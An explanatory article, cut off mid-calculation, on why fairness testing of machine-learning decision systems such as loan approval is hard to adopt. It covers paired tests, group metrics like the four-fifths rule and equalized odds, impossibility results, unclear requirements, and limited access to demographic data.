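# Why fairness testing is hard to adopt in software teams, especially for testers without machine-learning expertise

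## What fairness testing is and how it differs from ordinary software testing

Fairness testing is the practice of running software, or examining the data behind it, to find behaviour that violates a stated fairness condition. The software usually makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose job application reaches a recruiter, or which defendant a court treats as dangerous. The condition usually concerns a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not improperly influence those decisions. Software engineers took up the subject around 2008, but the current version of *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, found that 89% of the field's publications had appeared since 2019.

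One of the best-known failures involved a tool that US courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. According to *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. A failure like this produces no crash or error message, so someone has to compare outcomes across groups to detect it.

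### Testing a written rule and testing a learned one

An ordinary software test gives the software an input and compares the actual result with the expected one. Suppose a shop charges £5 for delivery on orders under £50 and delivers all other orders free. A tester enters an order of £60 and records a pass if the software shows a delivery charge of zero. The rule that decides between pass and fail is called the test oracle. The oracle is easy to write here because somebody wrote down the delivery policy before a programmer coded it, and every order has one correct charge.

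A machine-learning model doesn't follow a written policy. To build a loan-approval model, a data scientist collects records of past borrowers (income, debts, whether they repaid) and runs a training program that adjusts the model until its predictions fit those records closely. The resulting decision logic is a large set of numbers that nobody chose individually. If the model rejects an applicant who earns £31,000, a tester has no document to check the decision against. A wrong prediction doesn't prove there is a bug either, because every such model gets some cases wrong.

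A single rejection is not evidence of unfairness until the tester compares it with other decisions. Chen and colleagues name this as a main difference from traditional testing, because the usual oracle checks the output for one input, whereas a fairness oracle must compare inputs and outputs across demographic groups. They define a fairness bug as any imperfection in a software system that makes its actual fairness conditions differ from the required ones. Under this definition, there can be no fairness bug without a required condition, and the people who build the software choose that condition.

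Their definition of fairness testing covers only activities that execute code, so it excludes manual inspection and formal proof. Running a script that scans training data for skewed labels still counts.

### Individual fairness and the paired test

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. Its general form uses two distance measures: $d$, for how much two people differ in ways that matter to the task, and $D$, for how much their outcomes differ. The condition is $D \le d$. Somebody has to choose $d$, and a different choice can change whether the software counts as fair.

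Most techniques for generating tests use a narrower condition that avoids the problem. Write $x$ for everything about an applicant except the sensitive attribute, $a$ and $b$ for two values of that attribute, and $\hat{Y}$ for the software's decision. The condition is then

$\hat{Y}(x,a)=\hat{Y}(x,b)$

for every $x$. Chen and colleagues list this as causal fairness. A tester checks it with a paired test. Say the tester submits a loan application from a 34-year-old woman with a salary of £31,000, debts of £4,000 and two years in the current job, and the software rejects it. The tester changes "female" to "male", leaves every other field alone and submits again. This time the software approves the loan, so the test fails.

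The tester never had to know whether this applicant deserved a loan. Software testers have long used the same device, a metamorphic relation, for programs whose correct output is hard to work out in advance. Without knowing the sine of any particular angle, one can check that a program returns the same value for $\sin(x)$ and $\sin(\pi-x)$. (Chen and colleagues use this example too, but print $\pi+x$, which is a slip in the sign.)

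A paired test can miss discrimination when the software never receives the applicant's sex. The two applications are then identical, so the test cannot fail, but other fields may carry much of the same information. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team deleted the sensitive attribute from the training data and found the resulting software about as unfair as before. They also cite Amazon's same-day delivery service, which in 2016 turned out to disadvantage neighbourhoods with many Black residents. The model did not use race, but it did use postal codes, which correlated strongly with race. Counterfactual fairness, a stricter condition, addresses some of this problem by also changing the features that the sensitive attribute influences, such as a career break after childbirth. To test for it, someone must first work out the causal relationships between the features.

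### Group fairness and the selection-rate ratio

Group fairness requires that a chosen statistic be equal, or close, across groups. The simplest version is demographic parity: equal rates of favourable decisions. With $A$ for the sensitive attribute and $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval, it reads

$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=b)$.

Equalized odds also uses the true outcome $Y$, where $Y=1$ means that the applicant would repay. It requires

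$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a,Y=y)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=b,Y=y)$ for both $y=1$ and $y=0$.

The first case compares true positive rates, the share of good borrowers who get a loan. The second compares false positive rates, the share of bad borrowers who get one.

Take 100 applicants from each of two groups, with these invented figures:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 50 | 30 |
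| Would repay | 60 | 28 |
| Would repay, and approved | 45 | 21 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 72 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 5 | 9 |

The approval rates are 50% and 30%, so demographic parity fails by 20 percentage points. Engineers often use a ratio instead of a difference:

$R=\dfrac{\text{lowest group's selection rate}}{\text{highest group's selection rate}}=\dfrac{0.30}{0.50}=0.6$.

The four-fifths rule flags any ratio below 0.8, so this system fails it. But the system satisfies equalized odds exactly, because the true positive rate is 75% in both groups (45 of 60 and 21 of 28) and the false positive rate is 12.5% in both (5 of 40 and 9 of 72). Whether the system passes therefore depends on which condition the team picked.

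The two checks also need different information. Computing the ratio requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups. Equalized odds also requires the true outcomes, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Either statistic can hide a problem within a group. Das and colleagues imagine a university whose applicants from one demographic come from two high schools. The overall admission figures can look fair even when most of the students the university admits from that demographic come from just one of the schools.

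The 0.8 comes from US employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the ban on discrimination at work. Under the guidelines in EEOC (2024), which date from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages one group. The same paragraph includes qualifications that a one-line ratio check omits. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. With ten applicants per group and approvals of five and three, the ratio is still 0.6, but assigning the eight approvals at random would produce a gap of two or more about 65% of the time. In the table above, chance would produce a gap of twenty or more less than 1% of the time.

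Computer scientists adopted the ratio as a ready-made test. Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe that many efforts to make models fair cite the rule as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law. In their example, a procedure selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.74.

The rule may not remain law much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on legal questions from within the Justice Department, concluded in a June opinion that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. National Law Review reported in July that the Commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing the guidelines' interpretive portions, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposed withdrawal had gone to the White House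 for review. If the withdrawal goes through, people who build American hiring software will keep using 0.8 mainly out of habit. The guidelines do not cover loans, so the use of 0.8 there was already borrowed from hiring.

### The eight steps

Chen and colleagues set out a workflow for fairness testing, which *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) lists as eight steps.

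1. State the fairness condition. Engineers write down which attributes matter and which definition applies, as they would for any other requirement.
2. Choose the oracle. For a yes-or-no decision it can simply require the same answer for both members of a pair. A model that outputs a number, such as a credit limit, needs a tolerance, because a £3 difference hardly amounts to discrimination. For a chatbot the oracle needs some way to judge whether two replies are alike, for instance in sentiment or politeness.
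3. Obtain inputs, either by sampling real records or by generating artificial ones. Themis, a tool from 2017, fills in the non-sensitive fields at random, varies the sensitive ones and counts how often the output changes. Random inputs can miss a lot, so Aequitas, which followed a year later, searches in two phases: it looks at random for a few failing pairs, then tries inputs close to those, on the hypothesis that failures cluster.
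4. Execute the tests and record the violations. Software libraries such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 can compute the group statistics.
5. Judge adequacy, that is, whether the tests were thorough enough for a clean result to mean much.
6. Report each fairness bug in enough detail that an engineer can reproduce and locate it.
7. Repair the software and test again. The second round usually has to include accuracy, since repairs for fairness often reduce it.
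8. Monitor the system after release, using the inputs that real users supply.

Research has concentrated on the second and third steps. Chen and colleagues' survey lists many techniques for generating inputs and many statistics that can serve as oracles, but it found no work on adequacy. Ordinary testers have several measures of adequacy, such as line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. A tester who runs 10,000 loan pairs without a failure has no comparable measure of how thorough the testing was. The survey also found no work on reducing the time and computation needed for fairness testing, which can involve retraining a model many times, and little on analysing or prioritising bug reports. Most of the work concerned testing before release, and little of it covered monitoring afterwards.

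The 100 papers also concentrate on a few tasks. Income prediction appeared in 49 and credit risk in 33, and both have public datasets. Hiring, for which US agencies wrote the four-fifths rule, appeared in one.

Those counts stop in 2023. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) still describes a field that mostly feeds inputs to opaque models and watches the outputs, and neglects the larger systems around them. It argues that fairness testing needs its own adequacy criteria, test data design and oracles, and should not be an external evaluation that teams add after the model is built. It is a position paper, not a new count of the literature, but it gives no sign that the gaps have closed.

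### The parts a team can test

A loan system contains much more than a model, and unfairness can enter at several points.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bias in training data. Feature bias occurs when an apparently neutral field, like the postal code in the Amazon case, stands in for a sensitive attribute. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcomes are skewed, perhaps because past loan officers judged one group more harshly. Selection bias comes from how people collected the records. For example, a widely used dataset on reoffending covers one Florida county over two years, so it reflects local policing.

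The training program, the code that prepares the data and fits the model to it, comes next. Choices in this code that look purely technical can shift the outcomes for different groups. For example, the method a programmer uses to fill in values missing from real records can have this effect, as can the hyper-parameters, the settings that control the learning process. The program also relies on general-purpose machine-learning frameworks such as TensorFlow, and Chen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested one of these frameworks for fairness bugs.

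The model itself has attracted the most attention. Black-box tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tests also use the training data or the model's internal workings. Of the survey's papers, 53% cover black-box methods and 47% cover white-box methods.

A machine-learning system also includes conventional software around the model, such as databases, interfaces and monitoring. A database that drops the records of some groups will distort the next round of training, and an interface can favour some users over others even if the model is fair. Chen and colleagues found no fairness testing research on these components, even though they are the part of the system that professional testers know best.

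### Who does what in a software team

In most companies, a tester checks whether the product behaves as its requirements say, usually through the same screens that customers use. Programmers write the code and unit tests for small pieces of it. Data scientists prepare the data, then train and evaluate the models. Product managers decide what the product should do and when it ships. De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed staff on four AI projects at one company and found the same division in fairness work: data scientists tested models and datasets, programmers ran unit tests, and designers looked for bias in the interface.

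None of these jobs fully covers the eight steps. Chen and colleagues treat the first step as a negotiation between the people who build the model and those who own the decision, such as product managers and business strategists, and suggest consulting lawyers and compliance officers too. Choosing a group statistic takes some knowledge of what it measures. Running the pairs is ordinary work for a tester. Repairs generally fall to whoever controls the data and the training program, and testers rarely control either.

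De Souza Santos and colleagues describe industry adoption of fairness testing as limited despite extensive research. This seems odd at first, because a tester with no training in machine learning could run the loan pair above with a web form and a spreadsheet. The adoption problem is to explain why such a simple check has not become a routine part of the tester's job.

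## Deciding what counts as a pass

A paired loan test is easy to judge because the two answers have to match. For most other fairness checks, somebody has to supply the expected result. Testers usually take it from a written requirement, but fairness requirements are often missing or too vague to test.

### Rewriting a vague requirement

The position paper *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a loan system that must "ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background" as an example of a requirement nobody can verify. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos, 2025) repeats the example. "Fairly" could refer to approval rates, false positive rates or something else. "Financial background" could cover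 income, employment history or place of residence. Taken literally, the requirement would stop a lender from considering income. It also doesn't mention lending law, such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Suppose a tester asks the team for something better, and the team has these invented figures for one quarter:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Income above £30,000 | 400 | 160 |
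| Income above £30,000, and approved | 280 | 112 |
| Income of £30,000 or less | 200 | 240 |
| Income of £30,000 or less, and approved | 50 | 60 |
| All approved | 330 (55%) | 172 (43%) |

The team first chooses which groups to compare and picks women and men. It could add age bands, or combinations such as women over 60, but each extra group contains fewer people, so its approval rate is less certain.

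Next, the team has to choose a metric for "fairly". True positive rates require repayment records, which take years to accumulate, so the team instead uses the ratio of the two approval rates, which is 0.43/0.55, or 0.78.

The lending system's ratio of 0.78 fails the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8, but would pass if the threshold were 0.75. Nothing about lending makes either threshold the right one.

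The choice of population matters more than the threshold. The ratio of 0.78 covers all applicants. Within each income band, women and men have identical approval rates (70% in the higher band and 25% in the lower), so a test that compares only people with similar incomes gives a ratio of exactly 1. The overall gap exists because 67% of the men but only 40% of the women are in the higher band. Somebody therefore has to decide whether income is a legitimate reason for the gap. Boufaied and colleagues treat income and credit score as legitimate inputs to a loan decision, while Ramadan and colleagues describe a loan system's use of income as a potential source of discrimination because income stands in for age. Both positions are sensible, and a tester can't choose between them by running the software.

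Finally, the team has to decide how much to allow for chance. With 1,000 applications, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio (roughly, the values compatible with the data, allowing for chance) runs from about 0.68 to 0.89. If the test fails whenever the measured ratio is below 0.8, this system fails. If the test fails only when the whole interval is below 0.8, the system passes. If a stricter team requires the whole interval to be above 0.8, the system fails.

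The finished requirement might look like this, with the people who could plausibly decide each part:

| Item | Wording | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Women and men | Lawyers and compliance officers, after consulting the people affected |
| Metric | Lower approval rate divided by higher approval rate | Product manager and lawyers, once a data scientist has explained the alternatives |
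| Threshold | At least 0.8 | The manager who answers for lending decisions, with legal advice |
| Population | All personal-loan applications the system decided that quarter | Credit-risk staff and lawyers |
| Tolerance | Fail only if the whole 95% interval is below 0.8; report "too few data" if either group has under 200 applicants | A data scientist or statistician, with the tester |

Ramadan and colleagues say a requirement should specify whom to protect, which characteristics to protect, which attributes the software may justifiably use even if doing so disadvantages a group, and which notion of fairness applies. A tester would also need the threshold and the tolerance. Once all of this is in writing, a tester can run the check with a spreadsheet and a formula. Getting the decisions is harder, and most of them are up to people outside the test team.

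### Reasonable oracles can disagree

Even when a requirement is complete, a system can fail it and still pass another reasonable one. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, 60 people in group A and 40 in group B are creditworthy, and a model approves exactly those people. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But the ratio of the groups' selection rates is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, so it fails the four-fifths rule.

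The lender can reach 0.8 only by introducing errors that make the model fail equalized odds. It could approve eight people in group B who won't repay, bringing approvals to 60 in group A and 48 in group B. Group B's false positive rate then rises to 13% (8 of 60), while group A's stays at zero. Or it could reject ten creditworthy people in group A, bringing approvals to 50 and 40 and cutting group A's true positive rate to 83%.

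Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used this point to argue for equalized odds, which they proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Demographic parity would forbid even a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group, and in their view such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory". How convincing this is depends on how far the outcome itself reflects discrimination. If group B earns less because employers discriminate, its members may really be less able to repay loans, and a model that predicts this perfectly passes the disadvantage on. Anyone who wants lending to offset that disadvantage has a reason to prefer the ratio.

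A little algebra shows when the two conditions can hold together. Write $p_g$ for the base rate, the share of group $g$ that would repay. Under equalized odds both groups have the same true positive rate $t$ and the same false positive rate $f$, so group $g$'s approval rate is

$q_g = p_g\,t + (1-p_g)\,f$,

and the gap between the groups is

$q_a - q_b = (p_a - p_b)(t - f)$.

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or $t = f$. When $t = f$, the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about repayment. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove the same result in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with a hypothetical bank, where 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers and 200 of 2,000 young workers repaid their mortgages on time. In both groups, the bank's model shortlists 30%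 of those who repaid and 30% of those who didn't. It passes both fairness tests but selects borrowers no better than chance.

One recommendation is to check whether base rates differ between groups before relying on demographic parity. A tester could easily raise this in a planning meeting, but base rates come from outcome records, and teams often use demographic parity because they have no reliable ones.

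### What the impossibility results prove

There are several impossibility results in fairness, about different conditions, although people often speak of "the impossibility theorem". The perfect loan model illustrates the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. The two best-known results instead concern whether a prediction means the same thing in each group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values. In lending, the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay. For any yes-or-no classifier, it is tied to the base rate $p$, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) by the equation

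$\text{FPR}=\dfrac{p}{1-p}\cdot\dfrac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of $p$, the equation gives them different false positive rates. When $p$ differs, a system that equalizes both error rates cannot also satisfy predictive parity. The invented loan system with approval rates of 50% and 30% satisfied equalized odds exactly, but 45 of 50 approved applicants repay in one group and 21 of 30 in the other, so the PPVs are 90% and 70%.

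The result holds only if the base rates differ and the PPV is strictly between 0 and 1. Chouldechova states the second condition explicitly in the 2016 version of her paper, but later summaries tend to omit it. Without that condition, the result can fail. For example, a very cautious lender could approve half of the creditworthy people in each group and nobody else. Both groups would then have a PPV of 100%, a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 50%, even though their base rates differ and the model is far from perfect.

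Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending whose false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica's journalists and Northpointe, the company that made the tool, both measured correctly but used different oracles. The journalists criticized the tool after comparing error rates, and Northpointe answered that it satisfied predictive parity.

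Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
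- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate $p$. If positives average $s_1$ and negatives average $s_0$ in both groups, then $p = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0$ for each group. When the base rates differ, this equation must hold for two values of $p$, so $s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$, which is perfect prediction. The perfect loan model is therefore an exception to the theorem.

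*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) brings together the pairwise conflicts between fairness criteria that arise when base rates differ between two groups. If a score has the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, it carries no information about the outcome. Only a score that predicts the outcome perfectly can have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome and also mean the same thing in both groups. No score can have the same overall distribution in both groups and also mean the same thing in both.

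They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. As long as the two groups' data differ in any way, some criterion outside the checklist fails, even if their base rates are equal. This matters less to testers than it may seem to, because the proof counts almost any comparison of averages between the groups as a criterion, and the one that fails may be something nobody would call unfair. A test report should still list the criteria the system met and not call the system "fair".

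*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a model can have both predictive parity (equal positive predictive values) and equal true positive rates if the team accepts unequal false positive rates. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) allowed a small margin of error and, in experiments on five real datasets, found many models with nearly equal positive predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates, even when base rates differed moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues did prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which near-fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but how near depends on the margin of error allowed.

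Under Chouldechova's equation, if the PPV is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% in both groups, base rates of 50% and 45% give false positive rates of 20% and 16%. That difference is within a five-point tolerance. Base rates of 60% and 40% give false positive rates of 30% and 13%, a difference that exceeds it. Whether several criteria conflict in practice can therefore depend on the tolerance set in the requirement.

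According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the results for yes-or-no outcomes don't necessarily hold for a system that predicts an amount, such as a credit limit. The classic theorems also assume that the classifier doesn't change how people behave, an assumption that *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) relaxes.

Testers cannot rely on equalizing the base rates in the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues that resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual metrics then appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found a gap of about 10% when they measured against data from an audit study.

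### What teams measure instead

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, with experience in 23 countries, about how they turn fairness concerns into requirements and check them. Seven were AI or machine-learning researchers, and the rest included data scientists, engineers, research-and-development specialists, one project manager, one professor and one consultant. None was a tester. Participants averaged about four and a half years of experience, and most of the teams whose size was known had four to twelve people.

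The researchers recruited interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts. They left fairness out of the invitation to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Interviews averaged 45 minutes and followed a guide with 15 open questions. The researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

Twelve participants defined fairness mainly in terms of good data, ten in terms of the model's behaviour, and four as an ethical duty. One of the four, a machine-learning developer, said "I don't have a quantification for it". Another participant said it was the "first time I hear about fairness". The interviewers explained the term to people who didn't know it, so some of the better answers later in the interviews reflect that explanation.

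Several participants confused fairness with accuracy. When discussing a Covid-19 dataset, one AI researcher said the model is fair if its accuracy is above 80%. This doesn't work as a test oracle because high overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a small group. Suppose a model diagnoses 900 patients from one group with 90% accuracy and 100 from another with 50%. Its overall accuracy is 86%, so it passes, even though it misdiagnoses half the smaller group. The researcher gave better answers after the interviewers explained the difference between fairness and accuracy.

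Many participants assessed fairness with ordinary performance measures such as accuracy or the F1-score, which combines two kinds of error into one number. At most three of the 26 used an explicit fairness metric, though the paper gives two conflicting sets of counts. In one, three participants used explicit fairness metrics, 11 relied on performance measures and 12 did little or no evaluation. In the other, the numbers are two, 16 and eight. The most thorough participant was a data science manager who used Fairlearn to compare groups on demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, among other things.

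A participant who worked on chatbots had come up with something close to a paired test, in which the tester sends Christian and Muslim versions of the same query and calls the chatbot fair if the results are equal. The participant also described rephrasing queries many times and picking the ones where the chatbot reacted least to sensitive attributes. If the team also used those queries as test cases, it was selecting tests that the chatbot would pass.

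Ten participants said their organization had no official documentation of fairness requirements. One explained that everything went through internal meetings, which leaves a tester who missed the meeting with nothing to test against. Eleven used shared platforms such as Jira or Confluence. One of the clearest written requirements in the study was that a model "shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". This resembles a fairness requirement, but it compares road types rather than groups of people and sets no threshold.

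When asked about challenges in applying fairness, 12 interview participants mentioned data and only four mentioned unclear definitions or metrics. Data may be the bigger obstacle, or teams that measure fairness by accuracy may never notice that they lack a definition, because they always get a number. The interviews don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show what testers think, because information about testers came only from colleagues, who mentioned them as people involved in interpreting requirements.

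Specialists also confuse the terms. One version of the paper uses "statistical parity" and "demographic parity" as two names for the same condition, as is usual, but a few pages later describes them as separate conditions that are hard to satisfy together.

### Whose idea of fairness

A precise fairness requirement may still be wrong for the people the software affects. Barcomb and colleagues argue that current fairness tests mostly check whether systems match Western ideals, but present the result as universal. Evaluators choose demographic categories that are familiar in the West and define harm through Western ethics. They often treat the majority group's results as the standard and any departure from it as a deficiency. For instance, a lender in India that copied an American test plan might compare applicants by race and sex but not by caste.

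They also object to reducing fairness to a single number. An error that barely changes a metric may insult the person who receives it or give them dangerous health advice. They want underrepresented communities to help define the test cases, the adequacy criteria and the oracles, and they want testers to treat the inevitable disagreements between communities as part of the testing. In one of their examples, an oracle that demands full transparency about how a model behaves could clash with a community's wish to keep some of its knowledge private.

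These critics of standard fairness metrics report no measured case of a system that passed such a metric and failed a community's own test. Their argument is most convincing about choices that the formulas leave open. The equation for equalized odds works for any two groups, but somebody has to pick the groups and decide which outcome counts as a benefit. The 0.8 pass threshold also fits their complaint well, because it comes from American hiring guidelines but is popular in other settings.

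The proposal makes a tester's work harder because the criterion remains under negotiation. An automated test needs a settled criterion to return pass or fail, and a team can compare this month's release with last month's only if the criterion stayed the same. If several communities have incompatible criteria, a system may also be unable to pass, and the tester would have no authority to choose among them.

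One reply is that a team only has to fix a criterion for one system in one place. A lender could consult local borrowers, agree on a requirement, record who agreed to it and review it once a year. The tester would then have a stable oracle between reviews. Some teams already do a rough version of this. Ten of the 26 people whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said they collected fairness requirements by talking to stakeholders or experts. One data scientist met with the finance department and agreed to leave disability out of the model's inputs. A tester can verify that easily, though it doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. These consultations were mostly with managers, clients and colleagues, so they fall short of the community involvement that Barcomb and colleagues have in mind.

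Context can also narrow the choice of metric. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches metrics to uses by who is harmed by an error. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, because a missed case gets no further attention. Equal false positive rates matter for a decision to detain someone, because a false positive means holding a person who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient's risk score needs calibration.

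Error rates can differ widely between groups even when a score is well calibrated. In the book's example, two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Their positive predictive values are close (73% and 69%), but their false positive rates are 27% and 9%, and their false negative rates are 28% and 53%. A tester would have good reason to fail this system if they knew only that it detains people, but might pass it if they knew only that it helps doctors.

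Researchers have turned such reasoning into decision diagrams and rules of thumb. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists three sets of them and says they reflect how complex the choice is, since it involves the law, the interests of different parties and what people perceive as fair. Ramadan and colleagues propose a fill-in-the-blanks template for engineers, backed by a database of fairness concepts and laws, from which software could generate automated tests. When they published, the template was still a plan and they had no results.

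It is unclear whether any of these aids would help a tester without machine-learning expertise. A fairly simple experiment could test this by giving the same vague requirement to testers with and without a guide, then comparing how many in each group produce something a colleague can run. Neither Ramadan and colleagues nor Boufaied and colleagues report such an experiment.

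## Getting test data that covers the people affected

To compare a lender's approval rates between groups, the tester needs records that show which group each applicant belongs to, with enough people in each group to tell a real gap from chance. For a condition such as equalized odds, the tester also needs to know the right decision for each applicant. Testers can usually make up data when they run short, but that works less well here because a group test measures what happens to real people.

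### Why companies don't record group membership

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organizations about using demographic data to look for bias. About 80% worked in the US, and 34 worked for commercial technology companies. Almost all the interviewees described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. The main gap was data on race, which few interviewees outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services could get. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had data on gender and age.

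Privacy law was one reason companies often lacked demographic data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin but not gender or age, and legal teams at American companies often followed it too. Some companies feared that if they found discrimination and couldn't fix it, the evidence would surface in a lawsuit. Others worried about how customers would react to being asked for the data. US lenders had to collect demographic data for mortgages, but the law nearly barred them from collecting it for other credit.

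Even when a company has the data, testers may not see it. At the financial firms in the study, compliance teams with special access tested finished models and sent back the ones that failed, while the people who built the models never saw the group labels. This protects customers and makes it harder to design a model around the test, but testers outside the compliance team can't compare results between groups or reproduce a failure.

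*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) found the same problem through 35 interviews and a survey of 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. Of the respondents asked, 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographics would be very or extremely useful. Companies that sell software to American schools usually can't collect pupils' demographics. One interviewee pointed out that a school's overall figures are a poor substitute, because perhaps only its gifted pupils use the product.

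Neither study lists a tester among its interviewees. Both recruited partly through personal contacts and press coverage of bias, so their interviewees were probably more interested in fairness than most.

### What European law now allows

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally let developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change entered into force on 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers developers of other AI systems and companies that merely use AI, if the bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. Processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

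- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
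- The company's records explain why it needed this data.

The wider exception doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, but the duties for high-risk systems do. Those duties start to apply to many systems used in employment and access to essential services on 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A lender can therefore use the exception more than a year before it has to look for bias. National Law Review reported that a joint opinion by European data protection authorities in January recommended a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards for the exception.

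A tester who compares women with men doesn't need Article 4a, because sex is not a special category of personal data, though ordinary privacy rules still apply. Comparing ethnic groups generally requires the exception in Article 4a or another one, such as consent. A company can authorise its own testers to use the data, but the ban on access by other parties appears to rule out sending it to an outside testing firm. The exception also doesn't help a company that never asked its customers about their ethnicity.

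### Guessing group membership

Some companies infer the missing attribute. US lenders in Andrus and colleagues' study followed their regulator in using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a person's surname and where they live. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 40 × 3 to 60, or two to one, a probability of 67%.

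Wrong guesses about people's group usually make a gap look smaller. If a system approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, the true gap is ten points. Suppose the inference mislabels a random 20% of each group. If the groups are the same size, the approval rate is 48% for people labelled A and 42% for those labelled B, so the measured gap is six points. If group B is only 5% of applicants, most of the people labelled B are mislabelled members of A, and the measured gap falls to 1.6 points.

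Errors that aren't random can instead make a disparity look larger than it is. If the method tends to label Black applicants from rich, mostly white areas as white, and the lender approves those applicants more often than other Black applicants, the people still labelled Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. A tester needs some true labels to tell which kind of error has the larger effect. One financial firm used its few survey answers to validate the race data it had inferred.

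Practitioners disagree about whether to infer people's demographics at all. Doing so was standard among the US lenders, but a manager at a hiring company said it would be "deeply opposed" to the practice. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees, also in hiring, had helped build a tool that estimated sex and ethnicity from names and IP addresses. The team found it buggy and decided not to use it.

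### How many people a test needs

Suppose again that a system approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, and the tester sees a sample of $n$ decisions from each. The standard error of the measured gap, roughly its typical chance variation, is

$SE=\sqrt{\dfrac{0.5\times0.5}{n}+\dfrac{0.4\times0.6}{n}}=\sqrt{\dfrac{0.49}{n}}$.

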